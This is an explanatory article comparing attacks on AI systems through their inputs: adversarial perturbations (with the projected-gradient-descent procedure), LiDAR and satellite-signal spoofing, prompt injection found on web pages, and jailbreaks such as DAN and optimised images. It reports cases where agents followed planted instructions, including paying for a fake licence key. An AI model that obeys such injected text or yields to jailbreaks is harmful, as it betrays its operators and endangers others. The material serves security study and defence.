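# Comparing attacks on AI systems through their inputs: access, cost, transfer and physical feasibility

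## The four kinds of attack and how they differ

Input attacks on AI systems try to make a trained model go wrong by changing its inputs, such as images, audio or text, without altering the program, the model or its training data. Four kinds recur in the research: adversarial perturbation, sensor spoofing, command injection and jailbreaking. How much each matters in practice depends on the access the attacker needs, what the attack costs, whether it carries over to other models and whether it works in the physical world. The wider field, adversarial machine learning, also covers tampering with training data and stealing models.

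### What the models take in and put out

A perception model takes sensor data, such as a camera image, a sound recording or a set of distance measurements, and outputs a description of it. An image classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, and a speech recogniser produces a transcript.

A language model responds to text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page or document the model consults usually reach it as one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security weaknesses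 of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of slipping commands into a database through a field meant for data.

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the usual design in three stages. An encoder for each kind of input turns it into a list of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists, and a decoder writes the answer. The image encoder often comes from a model trained on images alone and keeps that model's weaknesses. So a vision-language model is exposed both to attacks that work on perception models and to those that work on language models.

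### Four definitions and where they come from

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output. The change is often small, and the attacker usually computes it by optimisation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the altered input also look natural and stay very close to a real example.

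The first clear demonstration on deep image classifiers came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

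Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each one within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution. They found an altered version of every picture they tried, on every network they studied, that the network misclassified but people could hardly tell from the original. In one set, altered versions of quite different pictures were all classified as "ostrich".

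The optimisation matters because random noise is much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them barely readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The idea is older than deep networks. By 2004, researchers had shown that altered messages could fool simple spam filters, and in 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar gradient-based method.

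Sensor spoofing means sending a false physical signal (light, radio, sound) to a sensor so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues demonstrated it on a commercial LiDAR, a laser range sensor, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They cite earlier spoofing experiments on satellite navigation and tyre-pressure monitors.

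A LiDAR sends out a pulse of light and times the reflection. The unit that Petit and colleagues tested had a range of 200 metres, so after each pulse it had to wait for reflections for about 1.33 millionths of a second, the time light needs to travel that far and back. The sensor treats any similar pulse that arrives within that window as a reflection and calculates the object's distance from the arrival time. The only real object was a wall one metre away, but Petit and colleagues made copies of it appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres. The sensor's tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars.

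They also shone a laser into a driver-assistance camera, which then failed to detect a vehicle ahead in a test video. They call this blinding and use "spoofing" only for fake objects, but both count as spoofing under the definition above. All of these experiments took place indoors and targeted only the sensors. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) targeted the perception software that interprets LiDAR data, and tried to create a false obstacle close to the front of a vehicle.

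Command injection means placing a third party's instructions in material that a model should treat as data, so that the model follows them. For language models, this is usually called prompt injection. In an early, accidental case in June 2014, an actor in a television advertisement for Microsoft's Xbox spoke a command, and consoles in viewers' living rooms carried it out. The history for language models starts in May 2022, when Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularized the term "prompt injection" that September.

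In a standard example, the text given to a translation tool contains an order to write something else, and the model follows it. In the first cases, the person typing was generally also the attacker. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the version in which a third party places instructions in outside material that a model later reads.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Users worked out the early jailbreaks by hand, and no single paper introduced them. The best known, a role-play prompt called "Do Anything Now" or DAN, spread among users in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for why handmade jailbreaks work. In some, the request creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. In others, the request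 comes in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

### One vehicle, four attacks

A hypothetical self-driving delivery vehicle uses a perception model to find signs, people and other vehicles in camera images, and a LiDAR to measure distances. A vision-language model acts as the planner. It takes in the camera images and written instructions from an operator at the delivery company, and writes out what the vehicle should do next. The planner's developer has trained it to refuse some routes, such as a street closed to traffic while children leave school.

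| Attack | What happens | Who attacks whom | What rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | A sticker with a computed pattern makes the perception model miss a stop sign | An outsider attacks the operator and other road users, through the perception model | Accuracy: the model should describe the scene correctly |
| Sensor spoofing | A laser at the roadside makes the LiDAR report an obstacle on an empty road | An outsider attacks the same people, through the sensor | The sensor's truthfulness: its readings should match the world |
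| Command injection | A placard tells the vehicle to turn into a side street, and the planner complies | An outsider attacks the operator, through the planner | The user's authority: only the operator should give orders |
| Jailbreak | The operator words a request so that the planner draws up the forbidden route | The user attacks the developer's safeguards | The developer's policy: some requests should fail whoever makes them |

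The operator is the attacker in the last row, jailbreaking, and a victim in the other three. People often confuse jailbreaking with command injection, and the two can use nearly the same words. A company that trusts its own operators has little to fear from jailbreaks, but it still has to guard against commands injected through placards.

The sticker would not fool a pedestrian, who would see a stop sign with something stuck to it. Research on perturbations generally assumes this gap between human and model, though there is some evidence that the gap is narrower than it looks. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) computed perturbations of one picture on many different networks and averaged them to cancel out the noise peculiar to each network. The averages contained shapes that people could recognise, including the outline of a frog from perturbations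 of a tree-frog picture. Some perturbations may therefore work partly by adding or disturbing features that also mean something to people. However, the experiments do not rule out other causes, and a feature that appears in an average can be invisible in any single perturbation.

In a laser attack on LiDAR, someone standing beside the road sees that it is empty, but an engineer who looks only at the LiDAR's readings sees an obstacle, just as the software does. A more accurate perception model would not help much, because the readings are already false when they reach it. The vehicle would need another check, such as a second sensor whose readings can be compared with the LiDAR's.

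A human driver would read the placard and ignore it, knowing whose orders to follow. If the placard imitated an official diversion sign well enough, the driver would follow it too, and the attack would be ordinary fraud that doesn't depend on a weakness specific to the model. Only some jailbreaks would work on a person. A human dispatcher would see through a role-play or a cipher at once, but might well give way to an operator who invents an emergency.

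### Three cases on the border

Suppose an attacker plays a voice command to a phone at a pitch too high for people to hear, and the microphone's circuitry turns it into an ordinary speech signal. This is sensor spoofing, because the microphone outputs speech that nobody in the room could have heard. It is also command injection, because the voice assistant then carries out a stranger's order. Both labels apply because spoofing describes how the signal got in and injection describes what it did next. The Xbox advertisement injected a command through plain audible sound, without spoofing. An attacker could also make small computed changes to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as the command, which would combine perturbation with injection.

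An optimised image that makes a vision-language model drop its refusals raises the same difficulty. Jain and colleagues write jailbreaking as a perturbation problem:

$$\max_{\delta} \; P\big(C_{\text{harmful}} \in F(X+\delta)\big)$$

The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the inputs $X$, within a set limit, that makes the model $F$ as likely as possible to produce forbidden content. This resembles the search for the ostrich label, except that the goal is to break a policy rather than get a wrong label. Such an image is a jailbreak that uses a perturbation if the operator of the delivery vehicle uploads it, but if a stranger pastes the same image on a wall and the same model sees it, the attack doesn't fit the definition of a jailbreak because the user did nothing.

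The four terms classify attacks in two different ways. "Perturbation" and "spoofing" describe the means of attack, while "injection" and "jailbreak" describe whose rule is overridden and by whom. One experiment can therefore correctly count under two terms, which complicates adding up or comparing results by category.

The forum essay *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* rejects this vocabulary and proposes sorting attacks by what they exploit. "Cognition attacks", such as optimised prompts and odd encodings, recombine a model's internal mechanisms in pathological ways. "Generalization attacks" exploit situations where training left the model's correct behaviour undetermined, such as a plea from someone who claims to be acting under threat. The essay predicts that rewording and filtering inputs will help against many cognition attacks but do little against generalization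 attacks, which more and broader training data should steadily reduce.

This may well be the better division for someone designing defences. It is harder to apply to a list of published attacks, because it requires knowing why each attack worked, and the essay offers no test for that. A reader can usually tell from the scenario who attacked whom and which rule was broken.

The last case is a written label. Some image classifiers learned from pictures paired with captions, so they treat a word in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows. If someone writes "clock" on a mug, such a model may answer "clock". This is a crude adversarial perturbation, because it changes the input and makes the output wrong, although the change is easy to see and takes no computation. It is not command injection, because the word gives no order and a classifier has no instructions to follow. Jain and colleagues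 group typographic attacks like this one with prompt injection and jailbreaking, as ways to exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions. That description fits a planner that turns left after reading "turn left", but not a classifier that mislabels a mug.

### How the NIST taxonomy sorts them

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks first by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's goal and capabilities. For both types, the goals include breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Attackers of generative systems can also aim for misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what the system will produce. The taxonomy lists some attacks several times because one technique can serve several goals.

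NIST places adversarial perturbation under "evasion", in the predictive AI half of its taxonomy. Evasion also includes attacks whose inputs are not computed. NIST's real-world examples include people who wore masks or wigs to get past a face-recognition check, and a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. The study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

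In the NIST taxonomy, a jailbreak is a type of "direct prompting attack", meaning an attack by the system's main user. "Prompt injection" covers any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a more trusted party's instructions, including attacks by the user. Command injection, as defined above, corresponds to NIST's "indirect prompt injection". A reader who sees a success rate for "prompt injection" therefore has to check which meaning the researchers used.

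The optimised image has the clearest precedent of the borderline cases. Vassilev and colleagues classify optimised text prompts as direct prompting, though they note the similarity to evasion, so an image that a user optimises for the same purpose presumably belongs there too. They classify computed changes to a speech recording as evasion, even when the attacker chooses the resulting transcript. The mug with "clock" on it would also count as evasion, because a classifier gives it the wrong class.

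The inaudible command has no obvious place in the taxonomy, because the index has no entry for sensor spoofing. LiDAR appears only as one kind of image data. This is probably because the taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Jain and colleagues sort attacks on multimodal models by the attacker's main goal, with families for integrity, safety, control and training-time poisoning, but none for sensors. Of the 65 works in their main table, 58 involve images or video. Their framework starts from the input that reaches the model, whereas a false LiDAR echo corrupts the data before that point.

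## Who the attacker is and what access they have

Researchers usually describe an attacker's access as "white-box" or "black-box", depending on what the attacker knows about the model. These terms don't cover which of the model's inputs the attacker can control, and an attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. An engineer who leaves the company that built the delivery vehicle's planner and keeps a copy of its weights has white-box access, but from the pavement she can do little more than hold up a placard. The vehicle's operator has never seen the weights but can type any text and upload any image.

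### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if any part of the input changed slightly. Szegedy and colleagues had this kind of access to the networks they fooled.

Black-box attackers have less access, and how much they have varies. Some models return a score with each answer, such as 83% for "stop sign", so the attacker can tell whether a small change helped before the answer changes. Others return only the answer. An attacker may also be unable to query the target at all, and must either guess or prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect.

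Papers define "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares several published definitions. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. In one paper a black-box attacker cannot get data to build a surrogate model, while in another the attacker starts with ready-made models for the same task.

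In sensor research, "white-box" and "black-box" can refer to the attacker's knowledge of the sensor instead of the model. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles and defences against such attacks. It classes radar spoofing as white-box if the attacker knows the radar's signal parameters, and black-box if the attacker has to estimate them by observing the radar's transmissions. Either attacker may know nothing about the neural network that interprets the radar data.

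### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker who controls the raw pixels can set every value in the file the model receives. Someone who puts an object in the scene has less control, because the camera's angle and the light also affect the pixels. The user normally controls the prompt field. Almost anyone who can publish can plant an attack in a web page or document, but they have to wait for a model to read it and don't know what the user will have asked. An attacker who targets the sensor's hardware needs equipment that can send it a suitable signal, usually from nearby.

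| Attack | Usual point of entry | Least knowledge that can be enough | Use of further knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Raw pixels or sound samples; an object in the scene | No contact with the target: a blind change, or one computed on a surrogate | Scores or gradients guide the search |
| Sensor spoofing | The sensor's hardware | Nothing about the model, but something about the sensor's signal | Weights help the attacker choose false readings that the perception model will accept |
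| Command injection | A web page or document; a sign or sound in the scene | No contact with the target | Outputs let the attacker test the wording in advance |
| Jailbreak | The prompt field, including uploaded images | Outputs only | Gradients let the attacker optimise the text or image |

A jailbreaker always interacts with the target model, because the attacker is the user. Someone who injects a command through a web page may never learn which model processed it, or whether any model did.

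### What the research assumes

The main table of Jain and colleagues lists 65 works. More than half of them (36) assume black-box access, where the attacker cannot see inside the target. Another 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume something in between, and 9 test attacks at several levels of access.

The count of 36 black-box works is weaker evidence of realism than it may seem. Jain and colleagues count attacks that transfer from a surrogate as black-box, so some of the 36 may depend on gradients computed on another model. The 65 works also include 11 on tampering with training, which is not one of the four attacks compared here. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English on multimodal models, so it leaves out most of the older research on image classifiers.

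Zhang and colleagues record the attacker's knowledge for each category of sensor attack. They conclude that many studies assume white-box access, that black-box versions are usually weaker, and that some assumptions are unrealistic for a remote attacker. Their example is an attack that sends false satellite-navigation signals to a vehicle to distort its LiDAR data. The attacker chooses the signals using the victim's LiDAR image, which someone outside the vehicle is unlikely to have.

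The two fields probably differ because researchers tend to attack the systems available to them. The best-known language models are closed but anyone can query them, while complete driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo and Autoware are open source.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* found a similar mismatch when it compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners who run AI systems. Every threat model applied to at least one practitioner's system, but research often assumed that attackers would have more information than they do in practice.

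### An attack computed on one model and pasted into another

Suppose an attacker downloads an open vision-language model, computes an image that makes it answer requests it would normally refuse, and uploads the same image to a closed commercial model. This is usually called a black-box attack, because the label describes the attacker's access to the target. But the attacker had white-box access to the open model, known as the surrogate, and used its gradients at every step of computing the image.

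The attacker needs a good enough surrogate. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) identifies three ways in which a surrogate can differ from the target: the source of the training data, the model's architecture, and the balance between classes in the data. Each can match or not, which gives eight situations with different prospects of success, and the term "black-box" covers all of them. With vision-language models, the attacker may also get some of the match without extra work. If the closed model's developer started from a public image encoder, the attacker can inspect a model closely related to part of the target, perhaps without knowing that they are related.

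How much the attacker interacts with the target also matters. An attacker who computes one image and uploads it has had no help from the closed model, while one who computes fifty, tries them all and keeps the one that works has used fifty of the model's outputs to select it. Both could fairly call the result a transfer attack, but the second attacker's image will look much more impressive if the attacker doesn't mention the other 49.

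If either attacker prints the image and pastes it on a wall, their knowledge stays the same, but the attack enters through the scene instead of the pixels. A useful description of this attack would therefore state what the attacker knew about the surrogate, how often they queried the target, and how the image reached it.

### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Applied to AI models, Kerckhoffs's principle supports testing against an attacker with full knowledge. The argument has four steps:

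1. A defender cannot tell how much an attacker knows. Weights can leak, employees change jobs, and an outsider may build a good surrogate.
2. An attacker who knows more can do everything that an otherwise identical attacker who knows less can do. A defence that withstands the better-informed attacker therefore withstands both.
3. The reverse is false. A defence may stop poorly informed attackers only because they haven't yet found the right method.
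4. So anyone who wants to know whether a defence works should test it against an attacker who knows everything about it.

Good historical evidence supports the third step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Some made standard gradient-based attacks fail by making the gradients useless, without removing the underlying weakness. Attacks designed to overcome this effect got past seven of the nine.

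The second step is sound if it concerns only the attacker's knowledge. But researchers often also give the attacker the best point of entry, with control over every pixel. A model that fails this test may still cope with any sticker a person could put on a sign, so the result is a poor guide to the risk from such attacks.

The analogy with ciphers also has limits. If an enemy steals a cipher's key, the owner can easily replace it and keep the cipher. A neural network normally has no such replaceable part, so if its weights leak, the developer has to retrain it, and the new version may share the old one's weaknesses. Good ciphers also pass Kerckhoffs's test, meaning they stay secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key. If every available model fails against a fully informed attacker, a pass-or-fail version of that test won't help a buyer choose one.

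### The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from universities and industry, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial perturbation. Their reasoning is mainly economic. An attacker picks the cheapest method that works, and a sensible defender deals with the most likely threats first. For example, an attacker who can get a phishing page past a detector by cropping a logo has no need to optimise pixels.

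They add that an attacker faces a whole system, of which the model is one component. Facebook's spam detection, one of their case studies, has four layers. The early layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response combines the results of several layers and comes after a delay. Some systems are "invisible", meaning that an attacker gets no usable feedback and may not even know that a model was involved.

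*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) applies the objection to generative AI, where attackers use prompt engineering, the trial-and-error wording of requests, instead of gradients. It recommends that testers prioritize simple techniques and attacks on the whole system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detectors, which scan traffic for signs of an attack. Outsiders have no access to the model's gradients, and operators don't let them query the system. The features that describe network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper considers blind perturbations more practical because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

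Blind perturbations are still adversarial perturbations, so the objection is narrower than its slogan. It casts doubt on one way of finding harmful changes but gives little reason to think such changes are rare.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that repeatedly tries a batch of small changes to an input and keeps the best result. The attack uses gradients to find where changes are most likely to help, but the paper points out that an attacker without gradients could choose the changes at random and otherwise do the same. This attacker would presumably need more attempts, and would still need some measure of progress, which is unavailable if the attacker cannot see the system's output.

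Another reply is that conditions have changed. The case studies behind the objection mostly concern phishing and spam filters, whose inner workings attackers could not inspect. With language models, anyone can now download open models similar to the closed ones, so an ordinary programmer can compute gradients on a plausible surrogate. Criminals may not bother, though, since plainly worded prompts often work too.

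The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to test whether a defence works, while the objection is about which threats to defend against first. Problems arise when a researcher presents a white-box result as a prediction that criminals will use the attack, or when a company treats the lack of such crimes as evidence that its model is robust.

### Injected commands found on web pages

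Command injection is the best publicly documented of these attacks outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injected commands on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 commands.

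In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed about 81% of the commands on their own sites. Another 18% came from contributors, such as people who write job postings, and less than 2% came from comments and similar user posts.

Their aims differ from those in most laboratory studies. Of the 15,387 commands, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model's work, for example by making it produce random text. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors (a command could have more than one aim). Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

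Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the commands, gave 13 models the pages that contained them in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the command in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text removes the cues that show which text the page hides from human readers. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with access to email or money would act on a command.

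All this fits the objection well. Most of the commands are fixed strings, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The people who wrote them show no sign of having studied a particular model.

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries and efforts to deter AI agents. It also found a few attempts at data theft, which showed little sophistication. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many there were, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

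Press coverage has been more dramatic. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The article draws on Google's scan and a report by the security company Forcepoint. Google's findings support the claim that these traps are increasing, but from a low level, and most of the attempts were crude.

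Some attackers clearly have criminal intent. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 called this the first known case of its kind. It describes such attacks as actively weaponised, but says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

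Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler sent its own agent to the page in a sandbox, and four of the 26 models it tested made the payment. This is evidence that the attack can work on an agent that finds the page, but the test didn't measure how many agents found it, and the article identifies no victims.

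The recorded cases depend on how researchers searched for them. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, then checked the matches by hand and rejected about half. Their method misses commands in images, most commands in languages other than English, and pages that show the command only to AI agents, and they call their count a lower bound. The search probably also makes the commands look more uniform than they are. They report that 99% of the commands directly override the model's task, but many of the search phrases were overrides. A subtler command, written as ordinary advice, would have been hard to find this way. Forcepoint also searched for known phrases.

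Common Crawl largely omits social media and pages behind a login, and it contains no private email or shared documents. An attacker who wants to rob one company would have good reason to use those channels instead of a public page. The security companies have the opposite bias, toward overstating the threat, because they sell protection and their most alarming finds make the best reports. Unit 42's article lists products that protect against the attacks it describes.

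### False satellite-navigation signals

Airlines and aviation bodies have reported false satellite-navigation signals for several years, especially near conflict zones. The attackers appear to be mainly armed forces, and they often seem to be targeting drones or missiles rather than the airliners that receive the signals.

Such an attacker needs to know about the receiver and the satellite signals, which are much the same for everyone, but doesn't need to know about any AI model. The false signals enter through the antenna. Zhang and colleagues explain that these signals must match the genuine ones in frequency, phase and timing. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signal gradually overpowers the real one, so the receiver's calculated position drifts without an obvious jump.

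These reports show that sensor spoofing happens outside the laboratory and that some organisations will pay for the equipment, but not that it defeats AI systems. A navigation receiver is not a perception model, and an autonomous vehicle usually checks its satellite position against data from other sensors.

The reports probably overrepresent crude attacks. A pilot notices when the aircraft's clock or position suddenly jumps, and has a duty and a channel to report it, but a carry-off attack is harder to notice. Counts of affected flights can also overstate the number of transmitters, because one transmitter may disturb hundreds of aircraft in a day. Nobody has a comparable reporting system for LiDAR or cameras on the road, where a false echo might look like an ordinary fault.

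### Computed perturbations used by criminals

There are almost no public records of attacks that use computed perturbations. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation. They also studied the commercial phishing detector that NIST cites, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the adversarial pages the researchers examined used decades-old tricks.

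This is better evidence than an empty database, because the researchers studied a system that criminals attack every day. But they looked only at pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A well-computed perturbation could make the detector confidently accept a phishing page, which would keep the page out of the sample, so the method is good at finding half-successful attacks but could miss the most successful ones. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" and call for forensic research on adversarial examples.

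There is some evidence of attackers between the two extremes. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study with practitioners, found signs of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use. This automation doesn't require gradients, but it suggests that some criminals search systematically for inputs that work.

Victims also have little reason to publish such cases and may be unable to recognise them. In a successful evasion, the system accepts the input as normal, and the altered file doesn't show how someone made it. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) urged researchers to build systems with alerts and suitable logs so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. Without such alerts and logs, a company that discovers a misclassified image may be unable to tell a computed attack from a bad photograph.

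## What the attacker may change and what counts as success

Every attack success rate depends on what the attacker may change and which outcome counts as success. Research on altered digital images has standard definitions of both. The other attacks have different limits and tests, and researchers disagree most about which to use for jailbreaks.

### The bounded perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Later work usually fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, study this version of the problem:

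$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ is a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. The pictures within the limit form a "norm ball" around the original.

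Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 8/255 as an example of such a limit in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A digital colour picture normally stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The attacker may change every number at once, but each by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 of these numbers.

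The standard method for finding the change is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone too far. If the limit is 8 and a value has risen by 9, set it to 8 above the original. This is the "projection".
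5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from another random point, and keep the best result.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each change, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection back into the norm ball.

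Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why a model's accuracy under this attack became a common measure of its robustness. Their experiments don't rule out a rare, much more damaging change that the search misses.

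The norm limit is an imperfect substitute for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing, which is harder to specify. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left can exceed the limit along every sharp edge, though a viewer would notice nothing. Rando and colleagues therefore call robustness within the norm ball necessary but not sufficient, and consider even this simplified problem largely unsolved.

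### Limits on the other attacks

| Attack | What the attacker may change | What sets the limit | Usual test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of a digital picture | Every pixel value, by a small amount | The researchers' choice of $\varepsilon$ | A wrong label |
| Printed patch or sticker | A small area, in any printable colours | What someone could attach without attracting attention | A wrong label or a missed object |
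| LiDAR spoofing | A number of false points within a certain angle | The laser equipment and where it stands | A false or missing object, or a vehicle that brakes |
| Command injection | Any wording, within the text that a third party controls | Who can write to which part of the input | A changed account or file, or a sent message |
| Jailbreak | Anything the user can enter | Usually nothing | A judge's verdict |

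Unlike an attack limited by a norm ball, a patch attack can change a pixel by any amount, even from white to black, but only inside the patch. Researchers therefore limit the patch's area instead of the change to each pixel. A result for a patch that covers 5% of a picture can't be put on the same scale as a result for a per-pixel limit of 8/255, even if both attacks target the same model.

Equipment is the main limit on LiDAR attacks. The number of false points depends on how many well-timed pulses the laser can deliver, and their angle depends on how much of the sensor's sweep the beam can reach. An attacker who injects a command can choose any words but not where they appear. For example, someone who plants a command in a product review controls only the review, so they cannot edit the developer's instructions or the shopper's question.

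### Why a jailbreak has no natural limit

Rando and colleagues attribute the difference to what makes an output wrong. A classifier's right answer depends on its input, so if an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct. Researchers therefore use the norm ball to ensure that the altered picture still shows a cat.

A developer who forbids bomb-building instructions forbids them regardless of the prompt. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original input, so there is no obvious limit on what the prompt can contain. Published jailbreaks include role-play, strings of gibberish, very long prompts and random changes to spelling. Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreak research lacks a narrow shared problem, like the norm ball, on which to compare methods.

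Rando and colleagues discuss a hard case in which a user asks the model to repeat a harmful text. If the model complies, the attack succeeds under a literal reading of the rule, because the output is forbidden. But the user already had the text, and Rando and colleagues say that the prompt reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. The example suggests that the rule is not entirely independent of the input. At least for dangerous information, success should depend on how much the answer adds to what the user supplied. Even that test may be wrong for hateful text meant for publication, because the harm lies in the text itself.

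Some researchers think that the lack of context makes jailbreaks easier to prevent, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every other answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that researchers could have set an artificial limit, such as a fixed-length prefix, but chose to study the attacks that users can really make. That choice seems reasonable for finding weaknesses, though it makes progress harder to measure.

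The other two attacks don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. With LiDAR spoofing, whether the output is right depends on what is on the road, not on the input. With command injection, it depends on whose order the model follows.

### A perplexity limit for text

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) propose a counterpart to the norm ball. They count a jailbreak only if it resembles text that people write. They measure this by perplexity, which is high when a text contains sequences that are rare in ordinary writing.

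They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection of a trillion tokens, which included web pages, books, Reddit posts and computer code. The estimated probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs. They add 1 to the count of every pair so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

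$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If every token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity limit at 38,276, which lets about 99.9% of ordinary text pass, and apply it at each position as they slide the window along the whole prompt. Because the measure uses a table of counts rather than a neural network, it works the same way for every target model, and anyone can see which token pairs made a prompt fail.

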